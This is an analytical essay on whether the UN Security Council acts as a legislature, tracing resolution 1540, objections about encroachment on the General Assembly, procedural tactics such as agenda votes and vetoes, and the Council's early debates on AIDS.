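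Resolution 1540 followed on 28 April 2004. Existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt mainly with governments, and the United States wanted to close the gap that left out terrorists and smugglers. The Council decided that all states must not help such groups obtain these weapons, as UN Press' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) records. States must also pass and enforce laws against attempts to obtain them, secure the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports. These duties reach well into domestic administration. South Africa warned that they could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, since many of the materials have civilian uses.

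UN Press' *Press Conference by Security Council President* (2004) summarises what Gunter Pleuger of Germany, the Council's president that month, told journalists on 2 April. He described the draft as the first major step towards the Council legislating for the rest of the UN's members. When asked how it differed from resolution 1373, he replied that 1373 had been the first step. He also expected that the Council would need to do more and more such work. Objectors who say the Council is becoming a legislature can therefore quote a Council president who supported the project.

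### The April 2004 debate

The five permanent members negotiated the draft for about five months before showing it to the ten elected members. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland then requested an open debate, and more than a quarter of the UN's 191 members asked to speak. Almost all supported keeping these weapons from terrorists, so their objections were mostly to the method.

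India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, objected to the Council's growing tendency to legislate for all states. He noted that the Council would both define the rules and monitor compliance, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" He thought that legislation combined with Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly. India also refused in advance to accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty. Nambiar (2004) repeated these points on the eve of the vote in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, but wrote that India generally supported the draft. India's refusal to accept such norms is hard to reconcile with Article 25, which has no exception for national interests.

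Egypt made the plainest legal objection, that the Charter gives the Council no legislative authority. Its delegate added that the Council deals with immediate and temporary problems and so is badly suited to writing lasting arrangements. Nepal accused the Council of creating something like a treaty by decree and urged it to resist acting as "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court". Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", and about rules on subjects that already had their own treaties. Of all the speakers' arguments, Mexico's was the closest to the one governments now make about climate change or AI.

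Other states accepted legislation by the Council as an exception. Algeria agreed that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate but wanted it to act because the danger was urgent and no binding rules existed. Switzerland and South Korea took similar positions, and Singapore's ambassador argued that a treaty would be ideal but could take years to negotiate. Without these states, the Council could hardly have claimed wide acceptance. They consented on the condition that the matter was urgent, which would be hard to meet for a problem that develops over decades.

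Chapter VII caused the most anxiety. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought the danger was real but not imminent, and so not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He feared that the phrase "combat by all means", together with Chapter VII, could later be taken as permission for sanctions or force. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), Brazil, Algeria and Jordan argued that Article 25 already makes the Council's decisions binding, so the text did not need Chapter VII, or needed it only for the first three paragraphs.

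This proposal shows that these governments feared wording that might authorise coercion. They were prepared to accept binding duties, at least on this subject. But they conceded a good deal legally. If Article 25 is enough, the Council can bind all states without finding a threat to the peace, a power that objectors should want to deny it on climate or AI. Governments fear Chapter VII, but it requires the Council to meet the test in Article 39 first.

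The sponsors revised the draft three times and gave several assurances. Akram listed the changes after the vote, and other delegates mentioned more (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004).

| Concern | What the sponsors conceded | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter VII might justify force | Britain, a sponsor, stated that any enforcement would need a new Council decision | The whole resolution stayed under Chapter VII |
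| The Council would write national laws | States act under their own procedures and choose their own penalties | Every state must still have such laws |
| States might have to join treaties they had rejected | References to treaties now cover only the states that are parties | The new duties bind states outside the treaties too |
| The rules might apply to past conduct | The word "henceforth" limits them to the future | Nothing of substance |
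| The new committee might become permanent | A limit of two years | The Council could renew it |
| The text ignored disarmament | A mention in the preamble | No new duty on states that hold such weapons |

China also had a reference to interdiction, meaning the interception of shipments, removed from the draft. All fifteen members then voted in favour.

Some of these concessions held better than others. Twenty-two years later, nobody has used resolution 1540 as authority for an invasion, as Akram had feared. But the two-year limit on the committee lasted only until its first renewal, and the Council kept extending the mandate, in 2022 prolonging it to November 2032. The limit was a small concession even at the time, because the draft under debate on 22 April had proposed six months. The monitoring also became very detailed. According to Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations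 Security Council*, the committee counted 64,076 possible measures for states to take in its 2016 report, or 332 for each of the UN's 193 members.

### Whether the Council became a legislature

*The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon 2005) is the best-known account of the change. Talmon quotes Pleuger's prediction of more legislative work, and calls such statements revolutionary because lawyers had long agreed that no international legislature existed. Like Marschik, he identifies legislation by its general and abstract character. An order to all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism is legislation by this test, but an order to Iraq to disarm is not, because it concerns one state and ends when that state complies.

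Talmon accepts that the Council can legislate, but only to maintain international peace and security. This limit does little to reassure objectors, because the Council itself decides what threatens the peace, and the dispute over new subjects is about what counts as such a threat.

Wang, a legal scholar in Shanghai, argues that Resolutions 1373 and 1540 bind states but did not give the Council legislative power, and that nobody should see it as the lawmaking branch of a world government. This distinction matters in legal theory because it prevents the Council from citing the resolutions as proof of a general power to legislate. It matters less to a justice ministry that has to draft the required laws.

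Hou (2023), by contrast, defends a legislative role for the Council within limits. She counts its resolutions on migrant smuggling as legislation, along with those on terrorism and weapons. If she is right, the practice has already spread beyond terrorism and weapons, the subjects that gave rise to it. But her classification is generous, because the Council's main resolution on smuggling, adopted in 2015, dealt only with vessels off the coast of Libya.

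The clearest successors to resolution 1373 are also about terrorism. In 2014 resolution 2178 required all states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and in 2017 resolution 2396 required them to collect data on airline passengers. Terrorism is therefore the one subject on which the Council has legislated repeatedly. Resolution 1540 was also partly about terrorism. Spain stressed this when it described the text as a continuation of 1373.

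### How often the next step follows

Most of the Council's thematic texts are not legally binding. The Council first debated HIV/AIDS in 2000 and climate change in 2007, but it has not imposed general duties on states about either.

In a 1992 presidential statement, the Security Council's fifteen members named both weapons proliferation and ecological instability as threats. The Council adopted binding rules on proliferation in 2004, but it has adopted none on ecological instability in the thirty-four years since the statement. The statement alone therefore cannot have led to the rules on proliferation.

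The two subjects that did produce general rules had other things in common. Both concerned violence by armed groups, a shocking attack had made the danger vivid, and all five permanent members wanted other states to tighten their laws. The record gives considerable support to the fear that debate leads to legislation when these conditions are present, but little when they are missing. Whether the permanent members agree on a new subject is therefore a better guide to what will happen to it than how many debates the Council has held.

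The permanent members now agree less often. Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade, partly because of the reaction to Resolution 1540 and partly because relations among the major powers have changed. In April 2024 thirteen members voted for a draft by the United States and Japan that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, but Russia vetoed it. If the Council cannot agree even on nuclear weapons in space, binding rules on a less familiar subject look unlikely for now.

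The veto protects states very unequally, though defenders of thematic debates often cite it as a safeguard. Russia can block a resolution that threatens its interests, while Nepal has to hope that a permanent member shares its view. No permanent member vetoed the rules adopted in 2001, 2004 and 2014, because all five supported them. During the 2004 debate, Pakistan said that five states with both nuclear weapons and vetoes were poorly placed to oversee disarmament. Britain replied, in effect, that the duties applied equally to the permanent members. However, a permanent member can veto any measure to enforce those duties against itself. When a journalist put this point to Pleuger, he conceded that it "was a problem".

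The veto can block the repeal of a bad rule as well as its adoption. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 have no expiry date, so they remain in force until the Council ends them, and any permanent member can block that decision. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. It is a strong argument for demanding an end date in any text that creates duties, but not for refusing a debate.

Elected members had more influence in 2004 than the debate over the veto suggests. Algeria, Angola, Benin, Brazil, Chile, Pakistan and the Philippines were all on the Council when it voted on Resolution 1540, the resolution that objectors now cite most often. If these seven developing countries had abstained, the draft would have received only eight of the nine votes it needed. They chose instead to improve the text, and all seven voted for it, with the Philippines as a co-sponsor.

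### Fifteen states and 193

Some governments argued that states should have a say in the texts that bind them, which is a separate question from how easily a text can be blocked. The Philippines became a sponsor, but its ambassador told the Council in 2004, "Those who are bound should be heard." Nepal complained that the Council's opaque procedure kept most UN members out of negotiations that would affect them. India wanted the new committee to include states from outside the Council that had relevant expertise. Pleuger quoted the American slogan "no taxation without representation" to argue for permanent seats for Germany and Japan.

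The NAM gave the argument its fullest form two years later. Writing for Malaysia as the movement's chair, Hamidon Ali (2006), in *Letter dated 15 February 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Malaysia*, asked the Council to take account of the NAM's position and enclosed a letter to the President of the General Assembly, Jan Eliasson. The movement complained that the Council was setting norms and establishing definitions beyond its powers. Citing Article 13, it argued that the Assembly, where every state has a seat, has the main responsibility for developing international law.

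The complaint about definitions matters because definitions decide whom a rule affects. Resolution 1540 contains a footnote that defines "means of delivery", "non-State actor" and "related materials". In the 2004 debate Pakistan asked who would judge whether a rocket was designed to carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. South Africa wanted lists of controlled items, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because vague terms would lead states to control different things. Every government can argue over such wording in a treaty negotiation, but only the fifteen members can do so in the Council.

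The NAM letter's language was more dramatic than the dispute that prompted it. The Council planned to discuss procurement in peacekeeping operations and sexual exploitation by peacekeepers, although the Assembly had already requested reports on both and was still considering them. The movement had a good case on procurement, because the Assembly controls the UN's budget, but a weaker one on sexual exploitation. The Council creates most peacekeeping operations and gives them their mandates, so it would be odd if the Council could not discuss what its own peacekeepers did to civilians.

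The letter also invoked Article 24, which lawyers have used to defend the Council. The NAM instead argued that the Council must account to all members through the Assembly because it acts on their behalf. The Charter provides for this through the Council's reports to the Assembly, but these are a weak means of accountability. In 2023 Portugal and Bangladesh were still asking for reports with more substance and analysis.

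India has made the same argument in the Assembly for years. The Hindu reported that Hardeep Singh Puri, then India's ambassador, objected to the Council setting standards, codifying law and holding thematic debates on subjects that belong to the Assembly or ECOSOC. His colleague K. Nagaraj Naidu went further, calling the Assembly the nearest thing to a world parliament and accusing the Council of expanding its remit by reinterpreting what counts as a threat to peace (Scroll.in, *UN Security Council is 'progressively' undermining the authority of General Assembly*). In November 2023 an Indian delegate said that the Global South has a voice in the Assembly but not in the Council, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Considers Economic and Social Council Report* (2023).

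Indian diplomats have also criticized the Assembly itself. Naidu blamed it for spending more effort on procedure than on substance, and the 2023 speaker reported a growing perception that it had lost touch with its basic responsibilities. If they are right, keeping a subject away from the Council would not be enough to ensure that another body dealt with it.

The Assembly can also continue its own work on a subject after the Council has acted. India had sponsored an annual Assembly resolution on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction since 2002. After the Council adopted Resolution 1540, India reintroduced its own resolution with a new paragraph taking note of the Council's. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2004) presented the Assembly resolution as a statement from a body that is "universal and democratic". However, the Assembly resolution could only call for measures, while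 the Council's could require them.

### What the representation argument establishes

One reply to the argument is that many developing states want the Council's attention. Angola welcomed its leadership in 2004, and Singapore supported the draft despite the doubts of other NAM members. West African governments facing Ebola asked for the Council's help in 2014. Small island states supported the Council's first climate debate in 2007, while the Group of 77 sent a letter protesting it. The NAM's joint statements are therefore poor evidence of what each member wants on a particular subject.

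This reply refutes the idea that developing countries as a whole want the Council to keep out, but it does not address the demand for a vote. An island state may ask the Council for help because no other body can act quickly, and still resent having no seat when the decision is made. Singapore made almost the same argument about treaties.

The harder problem is that the representation argument applies to everything the Council does. Fifteen states also decide for 193 when they send peacekeepers to a war or impose sanctions on a government, and few objectors want to move all of those decisions to the General Assembly. To use the argument only against new subjects, an objector has to explain why fifteen members are enough to decide on a war but too few to decide on a pandemic or a computer virus.

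Article 24 of the Charter suggests an answer. Members gave the Council its responsibility "in order to ensure prompt and effective action", accepting a small, unequal body in exchange for speed. That exchange makes sense when troops cross a border, but much less sense when governments have years to negotiate, since they would give up their vote and gain nothing. On this reading, the 2004 dispute over whether the threat was imminent was also about representation. Britain said that only the Council could act quickly enough. Egypt thought that the danger called for careful work on treaties, so it had less reason to accept the exchange.

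The argument is therefore strongest against permanent rules on slow-moving problems and weak against emergency responses. It is weakest against open debates, where states outside the Council can speak and no decisions are made. Liechtenstein pointed out in 2004 that such debates help the Council to act on behalf of all members, as the Charter intends. A government that demands a voice weakens its case if it then opposes an open debate.

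### Whether objectors follow their own rule

India joined the Council for 2021–2022 and presided over it in August 2021. On 9 August Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired an open debate on maritime security, which ended in a presidential statement. Other bodies already dealt with this thematic subject. The Assembly reviews the oceans and the law of the sea every year, and the International Maritime Organization is a specialized agency for shipping. Modi's proposals covered free trade, plastic pollution, oil spills and overfishing as well as piracy and terrorism. Four months later India voted against a draft Council resolution on climate change.

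India's debate is partly defensible. Piracy and attacks on ships involve armed violence, and the Council had authorised action against Somali pirates since 2008. India could also say that its debate produced only a statement, which created no new duties. But overfishing and plastic pollution are as much economic and environmental matters as drought or rising seas. Under the rule Puri stated in the Assembly, India should have left them to other bodies. In practice, India seems to distinguish between useful thematic debates and unwelcome ones, a distinction the Charter does not make.

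China and Russia are open to the same criticism. Russia co-sponsored resolution 1540 and described itself as one of its initiators. Both voted for resolution 2178, which required every state to make certain acts crimes. Neither opposed Council legislation on terrorism, so a general objection from them to the Council making rules deserves some scepticism. They can still consistently object that a particular subject is not a security matter.

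Russia also complains that other UN bodies encroach on the Council. In the Assembly in November 2023, its delegates insisted that primary responsibility for peace and security belongs to the Council, and that ECOSOC had exceeded its mandate by discussing a study on genocide and other atrocities. The Assembly had by then held emergency sessions on international peace because, as Indonesia put it, the Council had failed in its responsibility. UN Press' *As 'Intense Frustration and Disillusionment' Brew amid Raging Global Conflict, Economic Uncertainty* also reports that Egypt praised the Assembly's resolution on Gaza, which the Council had not managed to match. At the same meeting, Cuba demanded that the Council stop its tendency to "invade" the Assembly's field.

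Russia's position is at least consistent, because it wants each UN body to keep to its own mandate. It also serves Russia's interests, since Russia can veto outcomes on security questions that stay in the Council and doesn't have to use its veto on other questions that stay out. The position is legally weak, because the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the Council's responsibility for peace and security is primary, not exclusive.

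The NAM's position looks less consistent, because it wants the Council to stay out of the Assembly's subjects but wants the Assembly to take up the Council's when the Council fails. The Charter supports this imbalance up to a point, because its express provision for overlap favours the Assembly. But the Charter does not support using "encroachment" as though the word had the same legal force whichever body is accused of it.

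A government's inconsistency damages its credibility but does not make its argument false. Pakistan had strong reasons to resist resolution 1540. It possessed nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had just uncovered a smuggling network involving its own nationals, so it benefited directly when the sponsors inserted "henceforth". It was still right that states with vetoes cannot credibly enforce disarmament on themselves. India campaigns for a permanent seat, and a Council reformed to include it would satisfy its complaint about representation far better than that of its smaller neighbours. But who gains by raising the question does not affect whether fifteen states should write permanent rules for 193. Nepal, which had no nuclear weapons and was not campaigning for a permanent seat, raised it too. It complained that the draft would impose heavy obligations on states that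 might lack the resources to meet them, and that most of those states had no part in writing it.

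## How an objection changes what the Council does

Nepal had no seat on the Security Council in 2004, so it could criticise resolution 1540 but could not vote on it. Pakistan had a seat, and the sponsors changed several passages it disliked. The same argument about encroachment can block a draft or only appear in the meeting record, depending on which government makes it and what that government can withhold. The table lists the main methods of objecting, roughly from weakest to strongest.

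| Method | Who can use it | Votes it takes | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or statement for the record | Any UN member | None | Almost nothing |
| Pressure for an informal meeting or an existing agenda item | Any Council member | None, but it works best if seven members might not support a formal meeting | The discussion still takes place |
| Demand for a vote on the agenda | Any Council member | Seven votes against or abstentions | A public defeat if it fails |
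| Refusal of a presidential statement | Any Council member | One | Little, since talks are private |
| Amendments that narrow a text | Any Council member | One for a statement; for a resolution, a permanent member or enough members to deny it nine votes | Pressure to accept the rest of the text |
| A clause reaffirming other bodies' mandates | Any Council member | The same | An implied admission that the Council may adopt the text |
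| Veto | A permanent member | One | Public responsibility for the failure |

The ranking reflects an objection's effect more than how hard it is to make succeed. For example, an elected member that cannot find the six allies it needs to block a meeting can still block a presidential statement alone.

### Objecting for the record

Any government can write to the Council's president or, if it gets the floor in an open debate, put its objection in the official record. Council members can also object during a meeting and then let it continue. In *Procedural vote blocks briefing in formal Council meeting on human rights*, an update to their reference book on Council procedure, Sievers and Daws (2018) describe three such cases from 1992. In August, four members objected to a briefing by Max van der Stoel, who investigated human rights in Iraq for the UN. In November, two objected to briefings by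 him and by Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who investigated the former Yugoslavia. Each time, the president noted the objections and the briefing went ahead.

These objections changed nothing at the time. But states that object avoid acquiescing in a wider reading of the Charter, and they deny sponsors an uncontested precedent. Sponsors do look for precedents. In 2018, for example, France justified a briefing on human rights in Syria partly by citing earlier briefings of the same kind.

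### Informal meetings and existing agenda items

Rule 2 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure requires the president to call a formal meeting whenever any member asks. But under rule 9, each meeting must begin by adopting its agenda. Members normally adopt it without a vote, but any member can object and force one. Most of the bargaining takes place between the request and the adoption of the agenda. Objectors may suggest an Arria-formula meeting instead, or a formal meeting under a general item already on the agenda.

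Sponsors care about the difference because a new item gives a subject a lasting place on the official list of matters before the Council. Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Procedural vote on new DPRK agenda item* that the first formal meeting under a new item automatically adds it to the list, where it stays for three years after the latest meeting on it unless the Council decides otherwise. In December 2014 ten members asked for a new item on North Korea to discuss human rights there. Australia rejected an "ad hoc or informal" format, given the gravity of the abuses. China objected to the item but lost the vote, with eleven in favour, two against and two abstentions.

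Objectors can also withhold agreement to the monthly programme of work. China and Russia did so in March 2026 over a briefing about the committee on Iran sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Plan of Work for March 2026* (2026). This had little effect because the programme only announces the Council's intentions and binds nobody. The UN counted 139 unscheduled Council meetings in 2025. The United States, as president, held the Iran briefing anyway on 12 March. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda, which it and China lost by 11 to 2 with two abstentions, Reuters (2026) reported.

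### The human rights bargain of April 2017

The United States held the Council presidency in April 2017, and its ambassador, Nikki Haley, wanted to hold the Council's first thematic meeting on human rights. She announced the meeting on 3 April although it was not yet on the agenda, according to the UN's summary of her press conference. Her mission proposed a new agenda item called "Human rights and international peace and security". In a concept paper described in Security Council Report's *Human Rights Briefing* (2017), the mission argued that abuses fall within the Council's primary responsibility "even when they do not have an immediate cross-border impact". It also asked whether the Council should receive regular briefings on emerging situations. A government worried about its sovereignty could reasonably see this as an attempt to put its conduct at home under permanent review.

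Reuters (2017) named six members that opposed the item: Bolivia, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Russia. A meeting needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so these six could not block it alone, and the outcome depended on Senegal. Reuters called Senegal's support uncertain, while Security Council Report counted it among the members that had signalled opposition. If Senegal had abstained or voted against, the United States would have had at most eight votes. China and Russia could not use their vetoes, so they were only two of the seven members needed to block the meeting.

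The United States gave way before the vote and held the meeting on 18 April under an existing item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", but kept almost everything else. The Secretary-General gave a briefing, and all fifteen members spoke in a discussion of more than two hours (Security Council Report, *May 2017 Monthly Forecast*, 2017). Ethiopia thanked Haley for her flexibility, and Senegal called it "fortunate" that she had used an existing item.

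Objections continued after the compromise. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2017), Egypt's delegate complained that some states were using human rights as "a back door" to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Russia's delegate said that the Council had never been one of the UN's tools for protecting human rights. Bolivia's ambassador read out the Non-Aligned Movement's paragraphs on encroachment and added a version of the representation claim, saying that some permanent members wanted to examine human rights in the Council because they, unlike the movement's members, would remain there for a long time. The British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, had already told the meeting that the debate was "absolutely not encroachment". China's ambassador spoke at length about preventing conflict without using the words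 "human rights", at least in the English record.

The objectors got the title changed and also kept human rights from becoming a separate agenda item. Russia made use of the lack of a separate item eleven months later.

### The vote of 19 March 2018

In March 2018 France, the Netherlands, Peru, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States asked for Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, to brief the Council on human rights in Syria. Hours before the meeting, Security Council Report's *Syria* (2018) judged that Bolivia, China and Russia did not seem to have the votes to prevent the briefing. The Russian delegate then told the Council that human rights were not on its agenda and belonged to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. China's delegate argued that such discussions eroded the functions of other UN bodies.

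The agenda received eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. Kuwait and the seven members that had asked for the meeting voted for it. Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voted against, and Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea and Ethiopia abstained. The UN's meeting summary and Sievers and Daws give the same count. The meeting opened at 3:19 p.m. and closed at 3:33 p.m.

Four opponents could not have stopped the briefing without the three abstentions. A French diplomat wrote on Twitter that Russia "and 6 other countries" had blocked the meeting, according to Fox News' *Catastrophic situation for rebel-held city in Syria*, and that count correctly includes the abstaining states. The UN's account gives no explanation from any of them. Abstaining is much less risky for a small state than voting against France or the United States, and on a procedural question it has the same effect as a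 vote against.

An objection can win a vote on the agenda without a good legal argument. The claim that the Council lacks competence is weak when the subject is a particular war, and the Council had been meeting on Syria for years. It had also heard from the High Commissioner regularly, up to 17 times in 2015. According to Security Council Report's *May 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018), every permanent member, including China and Russia, had itself sought such a briefing in the preceding years. Despite this inconsistency, the objection succeeded because seven members withheld their support.

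Sievers and Daws note that earlier votes of this kind had kept a whole situation off the Council's agenda, whereas the Syria vote blocked discussion of one aspect of a war that the Council otherwise discussed often. The earlier cases included Tunisia in 1952, Morocco in 1953 and Algeria in 1956, all then under French rule. The last of them was in February 1962, when the United Kingdom opposed a meeting that Cuba had requested about American trade measures. Four of the eleven members voted for the meeting and the other seven abstained, so the proposal failed. Western governments had therefore benefited from the method long before Russia used it over Syria.

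After the formal meeting was blocked, Zeid gave his briefing that afternoon in an Arria-formula meeting. Russia and China gained something by denying him the Council's formal platform and official record, but the gain was limited because Council members still heard him.

### Who usually wins a vote on the agenda

The Syria result was an exception. In the votes listed in Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*, China and Russia together opposed adopting an agenda or adding an item eleven times between 2005 and early 2025, and lost ten of those votes. Five of the ten passed with exactly nine votes, so each would have failed if one supporter had abstained. In October 2018, the Council had the same fifteen members as when it rejected the Syria briefing in March, and it voted on whether to hold a meeting about Myanmar. Côte d'Ivoire, which had abstained in March, voted in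 favour, and the meeting went ahead with nine votes.

Objectors can contest an item again because the Council must adopt an agenda at every meeting. By custom, a member that had lost a vote on a new item did not do so. *Second procedural vote on DPRK human rights agenda item* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2015) describes how China broke with that custom over North Korea in December 2015. Support for the meeting had fallen from eleven votes to nine, mostly because the Council's elected members had changed. Changes in membership have also increased support, and a meeting on North Korea received twelve votes in June 2024.

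China and Russia can together block a meeting on a new subject if five of the ten elected members vote against it or abstain. The Non-Aligned Movement often has about that many members on the Council, as it did in 2022. A united movement could therefore help to stop almost any such meeting, but its members seldom vote as one. In 2006 Malaysia, as the movement's chair, signed its protest letters about encroachment. In 2015 Malaysia cast one of the nine votes that allowed the Council to discuss human rights in North Korea, while Angola and Venezuela, also members of the movement, voted against.

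An objector that loses a procedural vote shows in public how few members agree with it, and the meeting usually follows within minutes. This helps explain why such votes were quite rare in the preceding quarter-century, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast March 2018* (2018). The possibility of a vote affects many more meetings than actual votes do, as the United States found in 2017.

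### Refusing a presidential statement

The Council agrees presidential statements by a no-objection procedure, in which the president circulates a draft and the text stands if no member objects. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Divergences over Annual Report paragraph on Western Sahara raise issues*, explain that the Council makes its decision at this step. The later meeting at which the president reads the statement out is a formality, and by long practice members do not reopen a text in between. A government with doubts therefore has to raise them before the text is agreed.

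A member that dislikes a statement but does not want to block it can dissociate itself from all or part of it. Lebanon did so in 2011 over a statement on Syria, and Venezuela did so in 2015 over two paragraphs of another. Dissociation is a political gesture with no legal effect, so the statement stands in full. It suits a government that wants its objection on record without being blamed for preventing the Council from speaking.

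Refusing outright is the more effective choice, and a member can do it without allies, a public vote or, often, a public explanation. In the first half of 2026 the Council agreed only two presidential statements, both on cooperation with Arab regional organisations. Members abandoned five other drafts, including one on the rule of law, in some cases after weeks of negotiation. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) lists the five without naming the governments that refused, whereas a state that blocks a meeting or vetoes a resolution cannot expect to go unnamed.

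### Narrowing a text

Many objectors would rather narrow a text than block it. They may ask the sponsors to limit it to peacekeepers, as the Council did in its first resolution on HIV/AIDS, or to one region or conflict. Such a limit partly answers the competence claim, because it ties the subject to something the Council already handles. It also answers much of the sovereignty claim, since a text about peacekeepers requires most governments to do little at home.

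A Council member's power to narrow a text depends on its power to block it. Any member can block a presidential statement. A permanent member can veto a resolution, but an elected member has leverage over one only if the sponsors need its vote or value unanimity. The United States now uses its leverage on thematic issues, where its position has moved closer to those of China and Russia. According to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States often had references to "climate change" and "gender" removed from Council texts in 2025. It also had "as applicable" added to references to the laws of war, which leaves room to argue that a given rule does not apply.

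Objectors can best narrow a draft in private, before the vote, and have usually lost the chance to bargain by the time it is held. A formal amendment needs nine votes and can itself be vetoed. In February 2025 European members proposed adding Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity to an American draft on the war there. Russia vetoed two of the amendments, and the Council then adopted the draft without them.

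Rewriting a resolution has a drawback that the objecting government may notice only later. The government will find it awkward to vote against the result, and harder still to argue afterwards that the Council had no business with the subject, because it accepted the Council's role in return for limiting that role.

### Clauses that reaffirm other bodies' mandates

Another compromise keeps the subject in the text but adds a sentence recognising the responsibilities of the General Assembly, ECOSOC or a specialized forum. Council texts on both disease and climate change contain such clauses, usually in the opening or general paragraphs, where they don't require anyone to act. Sponsors rarely claim that the Council should lead on the whole subject, so they can easily accept these clauses. In the 2017 debate, Sweden's ambassador said he "absolutely" agreed that the Human Rights Council was the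 UN's main human rights body, but he still wanted the Security Council to hear more about human rights.

The clause mainly protects objectors in later disputes. It makes the text harder to cite as proof that states had agreed to transfer the subject to the Council, and it gives diplomats agreed words to quote when someone proposes a stronger measure. A clause that names a particular forum is more useful for this than one that only calls for respect for "other organs", because it identifies where the work should continue.

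The wording can also help sponsors. In August 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2171 on conflict prevention, which recognised the role of the High Commissioner's office and the value of its briefings for spotting conflicts early. Recognising the office's expertise also gave members a reason to invite it to brief them. China and Russia voted for the resolution, yet in 2018 they opposed a briefing by the High Commissioner, so such wording guarantees little to either side.

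The Council can respect the Charter's division of labour more thoroughly by letting the Assembly adopt the same text. In November 2025 both bodies adopted substantively identical resolutions on the UN's peacebuilding work. This approach gives all 193 members a vote on the policy, which answers the representation claim much better than a sentence in a preamble. But both bodies must agree, so it is slow and unlikely on a subject where the two sides already disagree.

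### The veto and its price

A permanent member can cast a veto without the support of other members, but a veto is also the most visible way to act on an objection. When Russia vetoed a climate resolution in 2021, it had to defend the veto in public. Since 2022 the General Assembly has normally held a debate after each veto, in which any member can criticise the state that cast it.

The Council can also respond to a veto by calling an emergency special session of the Assembly. That decision is procedural, so nine members can make it over a permanent member's opposition. *Draft resolutions on Ukraine to be voted upon* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) recalls that the Council did this over Ukraine in February 2022, when Russia's vote against had no effect. A state that vetoes a draft because it thinks the subject belongs to the Assembly may therefore see the subject sent there. But the procedure is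 meant for apparent threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, so sponsors could hardly use it for climate or AI in general without first claiming that the subject threatens the peace, which the objector disputes.

Permanent members can avoid much of this burden by making their opposition known early. In spring 2026 Bahrain and the United States prepared a draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which apparently had 138 co-sponsors. China and Russia expressed concerns, and the sponsors never put it to a vote. Mine clearance is a traditional security subject, so the case is not evidence about encroachment objections, but the threat of a veto works the same way on any subject. Because drafts dropped under such a threat never reach a vote, counts of vetoes understate the veto's influence.

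Permanent members can sometimes rely on other members to block a draft resolution. In early 2026 a draft won four votes, from China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia, while Latvia and the United States voted against and nine members abstained, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). It would have failed even without the two votes against, because it needed nine in favour.

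### Why opposition produces more meetings than texts

Suppose that ten members want the Council to take up a new subject, and that China, Russia and three elected members do not. The sponsors can hold a meeting, which needs only nine votes. They cannot issue a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members, and they cannot pass a resolution if China or Russia is willing to veto it. The Council can therefore hold any number of meetings on a subject that has at least nine supporters, but it cannot issue a statement or pass a resolution if a permanent member is determined to block them.

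Both sides have reasons to settle for that result. The sponsors get a public event, speeches on the record and a precedent to cite next time. The objectors avoid binding rules on the subject without casting a veto, and they can restate their objection at the meeting. Sponsors who expect a text to fail may not draft one.

The Council's totals fit the pattern, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover the whole agenda, including wars that the Council discusses every month and missions whose mandates it renews once a year. In 2025 it held 255 formal meetings and adopted 44 resolutions and eight presidential statements, or about one text for every five meetings. In the first half of 2026 it held 104 meetings and adopted 16 texts, or one for every six or seven. Disputes over Gaza, Ukraine and Iran explain much of the shortage of texts, and the number of meetings has fallen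 as well.

Presidential statements are a better comparison, because few of them are routine renewals. The Council issued an average of 22 a year from 2011 to 2020 but only eight in 2025. A sponsor of a new subject now needs unanimity from a Council that seldom reaches it even on subjects everyone accepts as part of its agenda.

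## Health: HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19

Disease is an exception to the Council's pattern of holding many meetings on new threats but adopting few texts. Between 2000 and 2021 it adopted six resolutions on disease, all unanimously. Some states objected that the subject belonged to the General Assembly, ECOSOC or the World Health Organization (WHO), but they argued over wording and timing and then voted in favour. The effect of their objection is therefore easiest to see by comparing what the sponsors wanted with what the Council adopted.

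### The first debate on AIDS

The United States held the Council presidency in January 2000, and its ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, decided to begin the year with a debate on AIDS in Africa. The Council had never discussed a health issue before. His own staff were among the first to object, telling him that "it's not in the UN charter", as he recalled in a 2006 interview quoted by The Wire Science.

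Holbrooke worried most about Russia, China and France. In The Village Voice's *A New Kind of Crisis*, a news report on the debate, he said that France and China had signed on, while Russia opposed the meeting but would go along with it and refuse to speak. Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony* reported that China and Russia both refused to join in because they thought the Council was the wrong forum. The records fit the second account better. The UN Security Council's *4087th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000) lists Chinese and Russian delegates as present, but the United Nations' press summary, *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000), includes neither country among the more than forty speakers.

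Their silence did the United States little harm, since the two could not have stopped the meeting alone. By saying nothing, they also left no objection on record for later objectors to quote.

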